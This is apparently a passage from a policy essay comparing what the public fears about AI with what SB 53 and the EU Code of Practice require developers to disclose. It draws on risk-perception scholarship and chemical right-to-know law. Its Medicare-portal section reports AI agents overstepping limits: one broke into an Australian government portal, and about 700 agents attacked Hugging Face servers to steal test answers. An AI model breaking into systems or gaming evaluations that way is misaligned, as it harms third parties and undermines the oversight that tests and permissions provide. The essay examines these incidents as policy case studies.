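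The order changes again when people answer in their own words instead of choosing from a list. In another Pew survey, from June 2025, 57% of Americans rated the risks of AI to society as high, and Pew asked them why. The most common answer, from 27% of them, was that AI would weaken human skills and connections, which is close to cognitive dependency.

Fear also varies between countries. Across 25 countries Pew surveyed in 2025, a median of 34% of adults were more concerned than excited about the growing use of AI in daily life. The figure was 50% in the United States and Italy but 16% in South Korea. A law based on American fears would therefore poorly reflect what people elsewhere want, even though the same few companies' models reach nearly all of them.

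Pollsters rarely ask people what they want to know about AI, and when they do, they usually ask about AI's role in people's own lives. In Pew's June 2025 survey, 76% of Americans said it was extremely or very important to be able to tell whether AI or a person had made a picture, video or text. In *How Do People Feel about AI?* (2025), a survey of about 3,500 people in the UK by the Ada Lovelace Institute and the Alan Turing Institute, 72% said they would be more comfortable with AI if laws and regulations governed it, and about six in ten said the same about being able to learn how an AI system had reached a decision about them. People seem to want to know when AI is being used on them and why it treated them as it did. A safety framework contains neither kind of information, but these questions didn't include safety frameworks or incident reports as options, so the surveys don't show that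 people would reject them.

### Which fears do the rules reach?

California's SB 53 covers three kinds of catastrophic risk, which exclude most of the list. The EU Code of Practice is harder to compare with the list. Every company that signs its safety chapter must assess four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and "harmful manipulation", which means distorting the beliefs or behaviour of large populations or important decision-makers. Companies must also consider whether their models pose other systemic risks, and the Code's examples include risks to economic security, public mental health and privacy. A company could consider one of these, decide that it isn't systemic, and assess it no further.

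The table sets the fears in the Anthropic survey against these duties. The last column lists other laws that deal with the same fear.

| Fear (share of Americans worried) | SB 53 | EU Code of Practice | Other law |
|---|---|---|---|
| Job loss (64%) | Nothing | Only if the company finds a systemic risk, for example to economic security | Employers must give notice of mass layoffs |
| Cognitive dependency (56%) | Nothing | Only if the company finds a systemic risk, for example to public mental health | California's rules on companion chatbots cover a small part |
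| Misinformation (52%) | Nothing | Large-scale manipulation | EU rules on labelling AI content and on large online platforms |
| Criminal use (under 50%) | Only catastrophic harm, such as expert-level help with a weapon or a crime by a largely unsupervised model | Cyberattacks; other crime only if systemic | Criminal law punishes the offender |
| Surveillance (under 50%) | Nothing | Only if the company finds a systemic risk, for example to privacy | Data-protection law |
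| Terrorism (under 50%) | Expert-level help with mass-casualty weapons | The same weapons; cyberattacks | Criminal and weapons law |
| AI "going rogue" (under 50%) | Framework and assessments published; serious incidents reported in confidence | Assessed and reported to the AI Office in confidence | Very little |

SB 53 covers none of the three fears that most Americans share. One of the fears it covers best is AI "going rogue", which ranked below terrorism, surveillance and criminal use in the survey. Legislators chose the law's categories because the harm could be enormous, and the number of people who worry about a harm doesn't measure how large it could be.

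A company that signs the Code would tell the AI Office more about misinformation than it would tell California. But much of that information would stay confidential, so the difference between the two columns matters less to someone who wants to read about these risks.

Other laws fill some of the gaps, but they mostly put the duty on someone other than the developer. American employers with 100 or more workers must generally give 60 days' notice of a plant closure or mass layoff, and since 2025 New York has asked employers on its notice form whether automation was a cause. Freelance translators get no notice. Employees get it only after their employer has decided, though an earlier warning about which tasks the next model could do would be more useful to them.

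Developers could supply some of that warning. They test their models on professional tasks and can see what customers use them for. In its Economic Index, Anthropic regularly publishes data drawn from anonymised records of how people use its Claude models. It does so voluntarily and could stop without breaking SB 53. The data can show that customers give a task to AI, but not whether anyone lost a job as a result.

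The rules cover cognitive dependency least. California requires companies that run companion chatbots, which people use for friendship or emotional support, to remind users they know are minors, at least every three hours, to take a break. No comparable rule applies to a student who has a general-purpose model write all her essays. A disclosure rule would also be hard to put into practice because there is no agreed way to measure whether a model makes its users worse at thinking. For now, a developer could honestly publish only usage patterns and the results of any studies it has done.

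### What companies already tell investors

American securities law also requires companies listed in the United States to describe their material risks in public filings, and they can face legal liability for misleading statements. A risk is material if a reasonable investor would consider it important, so harm to anyone else counts only if it becomes a financial problem for the company.

Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues (2026), in *Whose Risks Count?*, tested how much of the harm from AI appears in these filings. They collected 9,001 incidents since 2016 in which AI contributed to harm, and 18,229 filings from 328 companies. AI models sorted both into the same 24 types of risk, and the researchers checked samples against a human coder's labels, which mostly matched. For 1,901 incidents, they could check whether the company had disclosed that type of risk before the incident and whether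 it did so afterwards.

In half of those incidents, the company did not disclose that type of risk before or after. In another 44.5%, it had disclosed the risk beforehand and continued to do so. In only 5.2%, it first disclosed the risk afterwards. Companies reported the incident itself in only 1.7% of cases.

Disclosure varied widely by type of harm. Filings disclosed the relevant risk for 67% of system failures, such as a model giving false answers or a car's driver-assistance software causing a crash, but for 2% of harms to the information ecosystem, democratic processes or the distribution of power. The paper gives two examples from November 2024, both involving Alphabet, Google's parent company. Google's Gemini chatbot told a student to die, a type of risk Alphabet had disclosed. Changes to Google's search algorithms cut traffic to independent Turkish news outlets by 60–80%, and none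 of the filings mentioned a risk of that type.

So company filings cover only part of the public's fear of misinformation. Companies often warn investors that their products may give wrong answers, because customers might sue or leave. They almost never warn that AI might damage public debate, a harm for which no individual has an obvious legal claim. Coverage of job-related harm falls in between, with 55% to 64% of employment incidents missing from the filings.

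Allmendinger and colleagues considered whether a few large companies could explain the gap, and found that it persists within the same company. Alphabet had previously disclosed the risk behind 66% of its system failures but none of its harms to society. Disclosure is improving overall. The share of incidents whose risk type never appeared in disclosures fell from 68% in 2022 to 26% in the first half of 2026, but for harms to society it has stayed near 100%, which suggests that disclosure of these harms won't improve with time alone.

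The study covers only companies that file with American securities regulators. This is a large gap because it excludes OpenAI, which was linked to more incidents than any company in the sample except Alphabet. The incidents come mostly from press reports, so harm that no journalist noticed is missing. The matching is also generous, since a company gets credit for mentioning the right type of risk in general terms, even if it says nothing about the product that caused the harm.

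### What large companies admit in public

Securities filings are written for investors, so a company might say more elsewhere. *Unmitigated?* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) covers a wider range of documents, including annual reports and AI policies. The researchers took the world's 100 largest listed companies and a random 100 from the next 900, and found 539 relevant documents. An AI model coded whether each company acknowledged any of the same 24 types of risk, and people checked every classification. A company counted as acknowledging a risk if it recognised that the risk existed or was relevant, even if it said nothing about dealing with it.

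Even so, 32 of the 100 largest companies acknowledged no AI risks. The researchers estimate that 62% of the largest 1,000 acknowledged none. The top 100 acknowledged discrimination most often (41%), followed by weapons and cyberattacks (35%).

Far fewer companies acknowledged the public's main fears. Of the 100 companies, three acknowledged inequality and unemployment, six acknowledged over-reliance on AI or unsafe use of it, four acknowledged loss of human agency, which includes people becoming "cognitively enfeebled", and sixteen acknowledged false information. These categories don't match Anthropic's list exactly, but the gap between 64% of the public and 3% of companies is too wide for that difference to explain.

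Saeri and colleagues also compared the results with an earlier study in which 272 AI risk specialists judged how severe each risk was likely to be by 2030. They found no clear sign that companies were more likely to acknowledge the risks experts rated as more severe, though with so few types of risk they couldn't rule out a modest relationship. The experts rated the concentration of power, competitive races between developers, and dangerous capabilities among the most severe risks. None of the top 100 companies acknowledged the first two, and four acknowledged the third. Of the 13 companies in that group that develop general-purpose AI, 11 acknowledged discrimination and only two acknowledged that a model might act against human goals.

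A company might manage a risk without publishing anything about it, or publish a good statement and do nothing. Saeri and colleagues found that 71 of the 100 largest companies described some measures against AI risks but rarely said which risk a measure was meant to reduce. The researchers left out OpenAI and Anthropic, whose shares weren't publicly traded, so the results apply more to large companies in general than to those the frontier laws mainly target.

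Their remedy is a standard list of risks. Every large company would report on a few common risks, and on others according to its industry and its role in AI. The expert study would provide the initial judgements about which companies should report which risks. A company that followed the list might still not report on cognitive dependency unless someone asked the public and added it to the list.

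### The Medicare portal

Loss of control is among the fears that the frontier laws cover best, so they should clearly cover an agent that broke into a government website. In June 2026, OpenAI was training its models to answer questions about Australian health data and government spending. One of its agents, an AI system that can carry out tasks by itself, was researching medical spending. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), which draws on emails and messages tabled in the Australian parliament, reports that the agent first tried and failed to get non-public data from a national health institute. Early on 19 June, Australian time, it hacked into a statistics portal for Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme.

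The agent retrieved public and non-public files. OpenAI later told Services Australia, the agency that runs the portal, that the agent had read parts of internal program files and settings and created a small test file on the server. The company found no evidence that the agent had seen patient records. Australia's defence minister said the portal held aggregated statistics rather than individual records, according to BOL News' *OpenAI AI agent gains unauthorized access to Australian health portal*.

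OpenAI's security team had documented the breach by 12 August, after reviewing billions of training and evaluation runs. The company emailed Services Australia about four weeks later, on 10 September, 83 days after the breach. The email went to an inbox for public tip-offs, where nobody noticed it until the next afternoon. The prime minister's office heard about it a week after that.

SB 53 probably didn't require OpenAI to report the breach to anyone, even though the law was already in force and OpenAI is a Californian company. Three of the four kinds of "critical safety incident" require actual harm, and there is no sign of any here. The fourth applies only when a model deceives its own developer. The agent got round an Australian website's restrictions, but there is no sign in these accounts that it deceived OpenAI.

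In a much larger incident in July 2026, about 700 OpenAI agents attacked the servers of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, to try to steal the answers to a cybersecurity test. An official at California's Office of Emergency Services told a state hearing in August that the attack "did not meet the threshold" for reporting under SB 53, according to Mission Local. But the Institute for Law & AI says it is "far from clear" whether the law required a report. It also notes that New York and Illinois define reportable incidents the same way California does, so their laws wouldn't settle the question either.

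The EU Code might reach further. It sets deadlines for reporting security breaches as well as serious harm, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks*. Breaking into a government portal looks more like a security breach than filling a disused German wiki with posts, as OpenAI's agents did in the incident that article covers. OpenAI could still argue that the Medicare breach wasn't serious enough, or that it had too little to do with Europe.

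If both sets of rules had applied, OpenAI would have reported in confidence to officials in Sacramento and Brussels, but neither report would have gone to Canberra. If the 15 days allowed by SB 53 had started on 12 August, California officials would have known by 27 August, two weeks before Services Australia. Australians would have had no right to be told anything, and Californians would have had to wait for the state's anonymised annual report, which must also leave out anything that would compromise a developer's trade secrets or cybersecurity, according to the copy of the law on Counsel Stack.

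Ordinary data-breach laws don't help much here. They generally require organisations to notify people whose personal information has leaked, and this portal apparently leaked none. Australians might still want to know that an AI agent had broken into a government health system, even if it didn't find their records.

Anthony Albanese, the Australian prime minister, complained to OpenAI's chief executive about the delay. His government now has a stronger case for the AI safety law it may introduce in 2027. By 24 August, OpenAI had also asked California to strengthen SB 53 (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*). Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws* quotes the proposal, which would require developers to monitor models in training for conduct that could bypass a third party's security and compromise its confidential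 information. Such monitoring might have caught the Medicare breach in June, but it wouldn't have shortened the four weeks between OpenAI's internal record and its email to Services Australia. OpenAI made its proposal during that period.

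## Should public fear decide what is disclosed?

The mismatch between what Americans fear and what SB 53 covers is a defect only if public fear is a good guide to what developers should disclose. Scholars have argued about public fears since the 1970s, mostly fears of nuclear power, chemicals and toxic waste. Some treat these fears as mistakes about how likely or how large a harm is. Others think people notice things that experts leave out, such as who agreed to a risk and whether the operator has misled them before.

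### Fear as a mistake

Stephen Breyer, then a federal appeals judge and later a Supreme Court justice, took the first view in *Breaking the Vicious Circle* (1993). One of his examples was a toxic waste site in New Hampshire that companies had already cleaned enough for a child to safely eat small amounts of the soil on 70 days a year. The remaining dispute was over another $9.3 million of work to raise this to 245 days, although the site was a swamp where no children played. Breyer thought that public alarm, Congress's reactions and scientific uncertainty fed one another, so that agencies spent heavily on small dangers and neglected larger ones. He wanted a small group of career officials, with some protection from politics, to set priorities across agencies.

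Cass Sunstein, a legal scholar who later ran the White House office that reviews federal regulations, explains in *Laws of Fear* (2005) that people judge how likely something is by how easily they can think of examples, a habit known as the availability heuristic. For example, tornadoes make the news, and people in a 1978 study by Sarah Lichtenstein and colleagues thought tornadoes killed more Americans than asthma, which in fact killed about 20 times as many.

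Sunstein also describes "probability neglect", in which people fear an outcome so much that they overlook how likely it is. In an experiment by Yuval Rottenstreich and Christopher Hsee, the typical participant would pay $7 to avoid a 1% chance of a painful electric shock and $10 to avoid a 99% chance. Someone who paid in proportion to the probability would have offered about 99 times as much to avoid the 99% chance.

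If Sunstein is right, a public consultation held a month after a widely reported chatbot death would produce many questions about chatbot deaths, even if another risk were more serious. He would give more of these decisions to expert agencies that weigh costs against benefits and are partly insulated from public pressure.

### What people mean by "risk"

Paul Slovic, a psychologist who had worked on the 1978 study, drew a different lesson from related research, which he reviewed in *Perception of risk* (1987). He and his colleagues asked people to rate dozens of activities and technologies for overall riskiness, and then for qualities such as how new, voluntary or dreaded each one was. They looked for patterns in the ratings, a method called the psychometric approach.

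Members of the League of Women Voters, a civic group, and a group of students both ranked nuclear power as the riskiest of 30 activities. Risk specialists ranked it 20th. The specialists' rankings closely followed the number of deaths each activity caused in a year. The lay rankings didn't, but ignorance of the death toll doesn't explain the difference. When asked how many deaths each activity caused in an average year, lay people gave nuclear power the lowest figure on the list, but they were worried about a year much deadlier than average.

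Most of the ratings fell into two clusters, which Slovic called "dread" and "unknown". "Dread" covers hazards that seem uncontrollable, involuntary and potentially catastrophic, and that endanger some people while benefiting others. "Unknown" covers hazards that are new, invisible, slow to show their effects or poorly understood by scientists. The more people dreaded a hazard, the more strictly they wanted the government to regulate it.

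These findings give Sunstein's opponents their best argument, because consent and fairness are good reasons to object to a risk. A factory owner who exposes neighbours to a one-in-a-million chance of death does something different from a climber who accepts the same chance, even though the expected number of deaths is equal. But the psychometric studies can't show that public dread is always justified. The early samples were small and unrepresentative, and a person may call a technology uncontrollable because she has misunderstood it.

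AI also complicates the usual complaint about lay fear. A powerful, unfamiliar technology that might escape control should score high on both dread and the unknown. Yet in Anthropic's survey, fewer people worried about AI "going rogue" than about job loss, one of the most ordinary harms on the list. In *Misfearing*, a reply to his critics, Sunstein (2006) says that people are sometimes afraid when there is little danger and sometimes neglect serious risks. For frontier AI, the second mistake may be the more important one.

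### Values or errors of fact?

Sunstein was answering Kahan, Slovic and colleagues (2005). Their paper, *Fear of Democracy*, argued that people form beliefs about danger that fit their cultural worldview, which it calls cultural cognition. Sunstein's account treats fear as a common human failing, so it does not easily explain why Americans disagree so fiercely about guns, nuclear power or climate change. If those disagreements come from values, handing the decision to experts removes people's values from the law along with their errors.

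In his 2008 article *Two Conceptions of Emotion in Risk Regulation*, Yale law professor Dan Kahan sorted the positions into three models. The "rational weigher" calculates costs and benefits, and feels afraid only as a result. For the "irrational weigher", Sunstein's citizen, fear replaces or distorts the calculation. The "cultural evaluator" asks what it would mean for society to tolerate the activity, and her fear helps her perceive a threat to something she values. For example, a parent may hate the idea of a chatbot consoling her child because she thinks comforting him is her job, without having estimated any harm.

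Sunstein replied that cultural cognition is mostly a product of limited information and reasoning. He agreed that officials shouldn't neglect people's values, but thought "it is hardly undemocratic for them to ignore people's errors of fact". Kahan and Slovic (2006), in *Cultural Evaluations of Risk*, answered that a real commitment to democracy rules out dismissing popular perceptions this way.

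Kahan then spent ten years testing whether Sunstein was right that careless thinking produces these disputes. If it did, careful thinkers should agree more with experts and with each other. In the Cultural Cognition Project's *Key Insight* (2016), he reports instead that the people most inclined to slow, effortful reasoning were the most polarised on contested subjects such as climate change, fracking and concealed handguns. In one experiment, people read a table of results about either a skin cream or a gun ban, with the same numbers in both. Those who were good with numbers usually read the skin-cream table correctly, but read the gun-ban table correctly mainly when the answer suited their politics. Attempts to replicate this finding have had mixed results.

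The research weakens Sunstein's diagnosis more than his conclusion. Clever people can reason hard toward a convenient answer and still be wrong about the facts, so their effort gives officials no more reason to believe them. But the research also weakens the case for leaving everything to specialists, who reason hard and have worldviews too.

Democrats and Republicans worry almost equally about losing jobs to AI, so fear of AI has not yet divided people as guns have. That could change if disclosure became a partisan cause. Kahan and colleagues concede that the best defence of Sunstein's programme may be that dry cost-benefit analysis keeps the law out of such fights.

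### The sheep farmers of Cumbria

Rain carried radioactive caesium from the Chernobyl accident onto the hills of north-west England in May 1986. For *Misunderstood misunderstanding* (1992), Brian Wynne interviewed sheep farmers there at length to find out why they had stopped believing the government's scientists.

The scientists first said that the fallout would have no effect. On 20 June the government banned the movement and slaughter of sheep in the affected areas, and scientists confidently predicted that it would last about three weeks. The ban then became indefinite. Farmers who followed advice to hold on to their lambs ran short of grazing and lost their right to compensation because they had not sold in time.

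The prediction came from a model based on alkaline clay soils, which bind caesium so that plants can't absorb it. The Cumbrian hills have acid, peaty soil, where caesium stays mobile and passes from soil to grass to lamb and back to the soil. Scientists took about two years to discover the mistake. Some farms remained under restrictions until 2012.

The farmers also knew things that the scientists needed to know. The scientists wanted to test whether spreading a mineral called bentonite on the ground would reduce contamination, so they fenced sheep into small plots. The farmers warned that hill sheep were used to roaming and would lose condition behind fences, which would ruin the experiment. The scientists ignored the warning, and later quietly abandoned the trial because of the problem the farmers had predicted.

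The farmers also had older reasons for distrust. They lived near the Sellafield nuclear complex, where a reactor fire in 1957 had spread radioactive material over much the same hills. At the time they poured away contaminated milk without much complaint. Thirty years later they learned how much the authorities had concealed, and in 1990 a television programme revealed that the reactor had been releasing radioactive material even before the fire. Wynne argues that people judge information about a risk partly by how the institution providing it has behaved. An Australian who distrusts OpenAI because it reported the Medicare breach so late is using the same kind of evidence.

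A Times Higher Education reviewer, in *Woolly thinking in the field*, found it unsurprising that local people had trouble with the science and distrusted experts. Wynne also chose a case in which the experts were badly wrong. The farmers were not right about everything either. Many accused the scientists of conspiring with a government that wanted to undermine hill farming. The bad advice they received explains that suspicion but does not confirm it. The farmers' knowledge of sheep and soil deserved more weight than their theory of the government's motives, and an organiser who listens to an affected public would have to make the same distinction.

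Better disclosure might have helped. If the ministry had said publicly that its forecast was based on clay soils, any farmer could have pointed out that his hills were peat.

### How easily do fears change?

If a few headlines can change what people fear, a disclosure rule based on those fears depends partly on who writes the headlines. Hoes and Gilardi tested this in three experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain (*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, 2025). Some participants read five headlines, with short introductions, about AI as a threat to humanity's survival. Others read about present harms such as bias and misinformation, or about AI's benefits, and a control group read nothing. Everyone then rated how capable AI was of causing different outcomes. In the later experiments, they also rated how likely each outcome was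 and how much it would matter.

The headlines about existential risk raised people's belief that AI could cause such a catastrophe by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale, in the two experiments that used that scale. They did not consistently reduce concern about present harms. In one experiment, people's ratings of how much those harms would matter fell by 0.42 points out of ten, which just missed statistical significance after correcting for the number of tests. A larger follow-up found no fall. So framing affects people's fears, but modestly, at least when they read five headlines once. The experiments didn't test the effect of months of news coverage.

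*Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes*, a blog post about the study, takes the result as a sign that people can add a new worry without dropping an old one. This is reasonable when people rate each worry separately. But a disclosure report has limited space and its writers have limited time, so different worries would still compete for both.

One of the study's less discussed results supports Sunstein's argument. Participants reasonably thought existential outcomes were less likely than present harms, but they rated the two as having roughly equal impact if they happened. This may be partly because a ten-point scale leaves little room above a serious harm. Even so, a regulator who allocated pages of disclosure by these impact ratings would give an extinction-level risk no extra weight for its size.

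Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) want the public to demand stronger rules on AI, including on catastrophic risk, so in *From Catastrophic to Concrete* they tested which messages would best prompt people to sign a petition or contact a representative. Each of 1,063 Americans saw 15 sets of four messages and picked the most and least compelling in each set. Messages about jobs did best, those about children also did well, and those about existential risk did worst overall.

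The test measured how compelling people found each message compared with the others, and participants did not have to sign anything. Wording also affected the results, since a single message about an AI therapist lowered the average for the whole mental-health theme. The results are therefore weak evidence of how dangerous people think AI is.

The paper recommends using the availability heuristic and cites the death of Adam Raine, a teenager whose suicide after conversations with ChatGPT led to a lawsuit. It acknowledges that such a case may make people think these deaths are more common than they are. Campaigners are entitled to tell true stories that move people, and companies also choose which stories to tell. But if a regulator then surveys the public and finds great concern about children, it is partly measuring the campaign's effect, and Breyer's circle would start again, this time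 with campaigners deliberately helping it along.

### A question is cheaper than a ban

Breyer and Sunstein were mainly worried about costly regulation. If the government bans a pesticide because the public wrongly fears it, farmers lose a useful product and may switch to something worse. But if the public wrongly fears that chatbots weaken students' minds, and the government requires a developer to report what it knows, the developer only has to write a few pages that answer the public's question with evidence.

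In this case, researchers have already found part of the answer. Hamsa Bastani and colleagues (2025) gave nearly a thousand Turkish high-school students different kinds of help with mathematics practice. Students with a standard chatbot did 48% better in practice than students with only their books, but 17% worse in a later exam without the chatbot. A version that gave hints written with teachers' help, instead of answers, largely avoided the loss. So the fear had some basis, but the useful information was about how the product worked, which a majority vote could not have supplied. A developer could report whether its study mode gives hints or answers, and whether anyone has tested it.

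Dividing the work this way keeps most of what is sound on both sides. People say which outcomes matter to them, as Slovic and Kahan would want, and their beliefs about how likely those outcomes are don't bind anyone, as Sunstein would want. But the line between values and estimates of risk is blurry. Someone has to decide whether to report deaths in an average year or in the worst plausible one, and that choice is about values even though the result looks like a statistic. Slovic's respondents would have chosen differently from his experts.

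The arrangement could also make reports too crowded to use. Omri Ben-Shahar and Carl Schneider, in *More Than You Wanted to Know* (2014), argue that mandated disclosures fail partly because each new one competes with all the others for readers' attention. Popularity is a poor filter, because a rule that covered any fear shared by a quarter of the public would cover all 20 harms on Anthropic's list. Sunstein himself, in *Too Much Information* (2020), says that governments should require disclosure only when it would improve people's lives. A short set of public answers, kept apart from the technical framework, would help readers but wouldn't save the developer any work.

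A more serious danger is that popular questions would displace questions about unfamiliar catastrophic risks. *Big bang, low bar*, a 2024 paper on public debate about risk, criticises calls to stop discussing AI's existential risks in favour of its present harms. It argues that the worse an outcome would be, the less likely it has to be before anyone can safely ignore it. A one-in-100 chance of harming 1,000 people and a one-in-100,000 chance of harming a million both amount to ten people harmed on average. People who have never heard of the second risk won't ask about it. The simplest protection is to let public concern add subjects to a report but never remove those the law already requires. This would crowd the report further, so the number of added subjects would need a limit.

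The third danger is false reassurance, which the Cumbrian farmers were given. A company could say "We found no evidence that our model harms learning" after a good study, a bad one or none at all. A study with 50 students in each group would miss a drop from the 50th to the 38th percentile about two times in three. A useful disclosure would have to include what the company tested, on whom, and how large an effect it could have missed. Developers may fear that admitting ignorance will make people trust them less, but *The science of the lambs* (Collins and Pinch, 2014) quotes a farmers' union representative who felt the opposite: "When a scientist says he doesn't know, perhaps there's hope for the future!"

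Disclosure can also cause alarm. Peter Wiedemann and Holger Schütz (2005) found that telling people about precautions against mobile phone radiation made them more worried about the phones. A reader who finds a chapter on cognitive dependency in a safety report may reasonably assume that the company has found a problem. The report could explain that the public asked for the chapter, which would reduce the misunderstanding among people who read the explanation.

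### The objection to participation itself

Even a well-designed process takes people's time. The philosopher Johannes Himmelreich (2022), in *Against “Democratizing AI”*, opposes calls for more people to take part more deeply in more decisions about AI, and makes five objections:

- the calls don't answer a real demand for legitimacy;
- participation duplicates the work of existing institutions;
- it uses a lot of resources, which leads to injustices of its own;
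- it is morally short-sighted, because popular involvement brings its own oversights;
- it is the wrong remedy for the injustices that prompt people to ask for it.

Himmelreich isn't against democracy in AI governance. He would make the agencies and officials who already carry out collective decisions more democratic.

The objection about resources is a strong argument against a duty to listen. A nurse who spends an evening explaining what her hospital needs to know is doing unpaid work for a very rich company, unless someone pays her, as assemblies pay their members. The objection about short-sightedness repeats Sunstein's worry in moral terms. Letting the public add subjects for disclosure, but not remove them, answers much of that objection.

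The objection that public listening duplicates existing institutions is weaker here, because those institutions have largely let companies decide what their safety frameworks contain. Himmelreich's own alternative could also include listening. A state agency would be more democratic if it asked affected groups what they needed to know before it wrote a publication rule.

Zimmermann, Zeppa and colleagues (2025) defend participation in *Don't Give Up on Democratizing AI for the Wrong Reasons* by identifying eight sceptical arguments that they consider plausible but mistaken. They accept that democratising AI may have drawbacks, but they want to stop people from rejecting the idea too early. Their argument leaves open how much participation any particular decision needs.

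Cohen and Suzor (2024), in *Contesting the public interest in AI governance*, also distrust much of what companies call participation, but they conclude that the public needs more power to object. A company that runs a consultation can keep awkward subjects off the agenda, and a search for consensus can hide that someone lost. Cohen and Suzor want people to be able to organise, appeal to bodies the company doesn't control, and get information from independent sources. Under their approach, a union or a patients' group could challenge a company for leaving a fear out of its questions, so that fear could still reach the report.

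### Experts and the public in turn

The US National Research Council, which advises the federal government on science, tried to settle the older dispute with a method. Its 1996 report, *Understanding Risk*, criticised treating a description of risk as a summary that experts write for decision-makers after the analysis. By then, the experts have chosen which harms to measure and whose exposure to count. The council recommended alternating analysis and deliberation from the start. Deliberation shapes what the analysts study, and their results inform the next discussion, which may show that they studied the wrong thing.

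The fear about students' minds shows how this could work. Parents and teachers say they fear that pupils will stop thinking for themselves. Analysts propose comparing exam marks with and without a chatbot. A teacher objects that marks won't show whether pupils still attempt hard problems, so the analysts also record how long pupils persist. Both groups then discuss what the results mean, which doubts remain and what a parent would need to read. The teachers help decide which effects are worth looking for, but they don't vote on whether the effect exists.

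The council's tests for a good process give equal weight to "getting the science right", "getting the right science", having the right participants and treating them properly. In Cumbria, the scientists failed the second test before they measured anything, because they had the wrong soil. The council's 2008 follow-up review concluded that public participation, when done well, improves the quality and legitimacy of environmental decisions. Many actual consultations are not done well, so the finding does not apply to them.

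The method is slow, and frontier developers release new models every few months. It suits questions that persist across models, such as effects on learning or what an emergency department needs to be told, much better than an urgent decision about a single release. The council also wrote for public agencies, which answer to legislatures and courts. A developer using the method on its own would choose the analysts, the participants and when to stop.

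## What happens when a hazardous industry must inform the public?

American chemical plants have had to tell the public about their hazards since 1986. In December 1984, gas from a Union Carbide pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people living nearby. The following August, a leak at the company's plant in Institute, West Virginia, sent more than 100 people to hospital. Congress responded with the Emergency Planning and Community Right-to-Know Act, the closest American precedent for making a frontier developer explain its risks to the people they might harm. Researchers have had decades to study whether anyone used the information and whether the plants became safer.

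### Local committees and a national inventory

Under the 1986 law, a commission in each state appoints local emergency planning committees. Their members must include elected officials, police, firefighters, health workers, journalists, community groups and people from the plants. Plants that store large amounts of hazardous chemicals send the committee an inventory every year. The committee writes an emergency plan, reviews it annually and answers residents' requests for information. After a serious release, a plant must notify the committee immediately, so the warning goes to the place in danger, whereas an incident report under SB 53 does not.

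The law also lets a company keep a chemical's identity secret from the public to protect a trade secret, but the company must reveal it to a doctor or nurse who needs it to treat a patient. In an emergency, the company must do so at once and can ask for a confidentiality agreement later. The state AI laws have no equivalent provision for hospital staff.

The national part of the law is the Toxics Release Inventory. It applies to plants that are in certain industries and have at least ten full-time employees. A plant generally has to report on a listed chemical if it makes or processes more than 25,000 pounds of it in a year, or uses more than 10,000 pounds in some other way. It reports how much of the chemical it released into the air, water and land and how much it shipped elsewhere. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) publishes the figures for every plant and chemical.

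Companies may estimate their releases instead of measuring them. But residents as well as the government can sue a plant that fails to report its releases. The Supreme Court weakened residents' right to sue in 1998, when it ruled that an environmental group could not sue a company over late reports that it had already filed.

### How much did publication achieve?

Reported releases fell by about 46% between 1988 and 1999, counting only the chemicals and industries that the inventory covered throughout. Some companies acted before the public had seen any figures. In the summer of 1988, for example, as the first reports came due, Monsanto promised to cut its toxic air emissions by 90% within about four years. Executives who had never added up their companies' pollution now had to, and they knew journalists would see the total.

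Investors also reacted. James Hamilton found in *Pollution as News* (1995) that the average company in the inventory lost $4.1 million in market value on the day EPA first published the data. Shameek Konar and Mark Cohen (1997) found that the companies whose shares had fallen most later cut their emissions more than others in their industries.

It's much harder to say how much of the 46% came from disclosure. The inventory has no figures from before companies had to report, so nobody knows whether releases were already falling. Congress also tightened the Clean Air Act in 1990, which forced many of the same plants to cut releases of the same chemicals.

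Some of the reported fall in releases was not real. A plant that cuts its use of a chemical from 10,500 pounds to 9,900 no longer has to report it, so a 6% cut in use removes all the plant's releases of that chemical from the total. Lori Bennear (2008) estimated that thresholds like this could explain up to 40% of the decline reported in Massachusetts. Scott de Marchi and Hamilton (2006) compared companies' reports with EPA's air monitors and found that large reported drops did not always match the measured ones.

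Disclosure probably reduced pollution, since the share-price evidence is hard to explain otherwise, but the evidence falls well short of showing that it halved toxic releases. A frontier developer that reports its own incidents could similarly improve its figures without improving anything else, so someone would need to check its reports against an independent record.

### Who used the information?

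Most residents probably never looked at the inventory. Mark Atlas, in *TRI to Communicate* (2007), found that few members of the public knew about it. Linda Bui and Christopher Mayer (2003) found that house prices in Massachusetts barely responded to the published figures, though buyers had good reason to care about them. Other studies find an effect on prices, including two that EPA relied on in 2017 and mentions in *Accidental Release Prevention Requirements* (2026), a proposal to change the chemical safety rules.

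Most people who used the data were specialists. When Frances Lynn and Jack Kartez (1994) surveyed active users, they found environmental groups using it to pressure plants, educate residents and lobby for new laws. So a resident could benefit from the inventory without having heard of it, as long as a local group had the time and skill to read it.

The local committees depend on the same kind of effort, which many places don't make. According to a 2023 survey that EPA cites, 2,554 committees were active and about 1,236, roughly a third of the total, were inactive or of unknown status. Even a committee that receives the right information may do nothing with it. In April 2013, a fire at a fertilizer company in West, Texas, set off an explosion that killed 15 people, 12 of them emergency responders. The company had reported its ammonium nitrate to local emergency planners, but the firefighters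 did not know that it might explode.

Researchers have rarely counted who comes to meetings about chemical plants, but they know more about who comes to other local meetings. Katherine Levine Einstein, Maxwell Palmer and David Glick (2019) matched people who had spoken at planning and zoning meetings in 97 Massachusetts cities and towns to voter records. The speakers were older than other voters, more often male and more often homeowners, and most opposed the new housing. An AI developer that held open meetings about its next model should expect a similarly self-selected audience, perhaps with AI enthusiasts and campaigners in place of homeowners.

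### Four versions of one chemical rule

The inventory mainly covers routine pollution. EPA created the Risk Management Program under the Clean Air Act in 1996 to address accidents, and the program now covers nearly 12,000 plants. A plant with more than a set quantity of a listed substance must analyse its hazards, adopt measures to prevent accidents, coordinate with local emergency services and send EPA a plan.

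The plan includes a worst-case scenario, which the plant calculates using EPA's assumptions. For a toxic gas, the plant assumes that everything in its largest vessel escapes within ten minutes in weather that disperses the gas slowly. It then calculates how far a dangerous concentration would travel and how many people live within that distance. A plant has only minimal duties if it has had no recent off-site accident and there is no school, hospital or other public place within that distance.

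EPA has changed its mind repeatedly about what plants should tell those neighbours directly.

| Version | What a plant must do for the public | Status |
|---|---|---|
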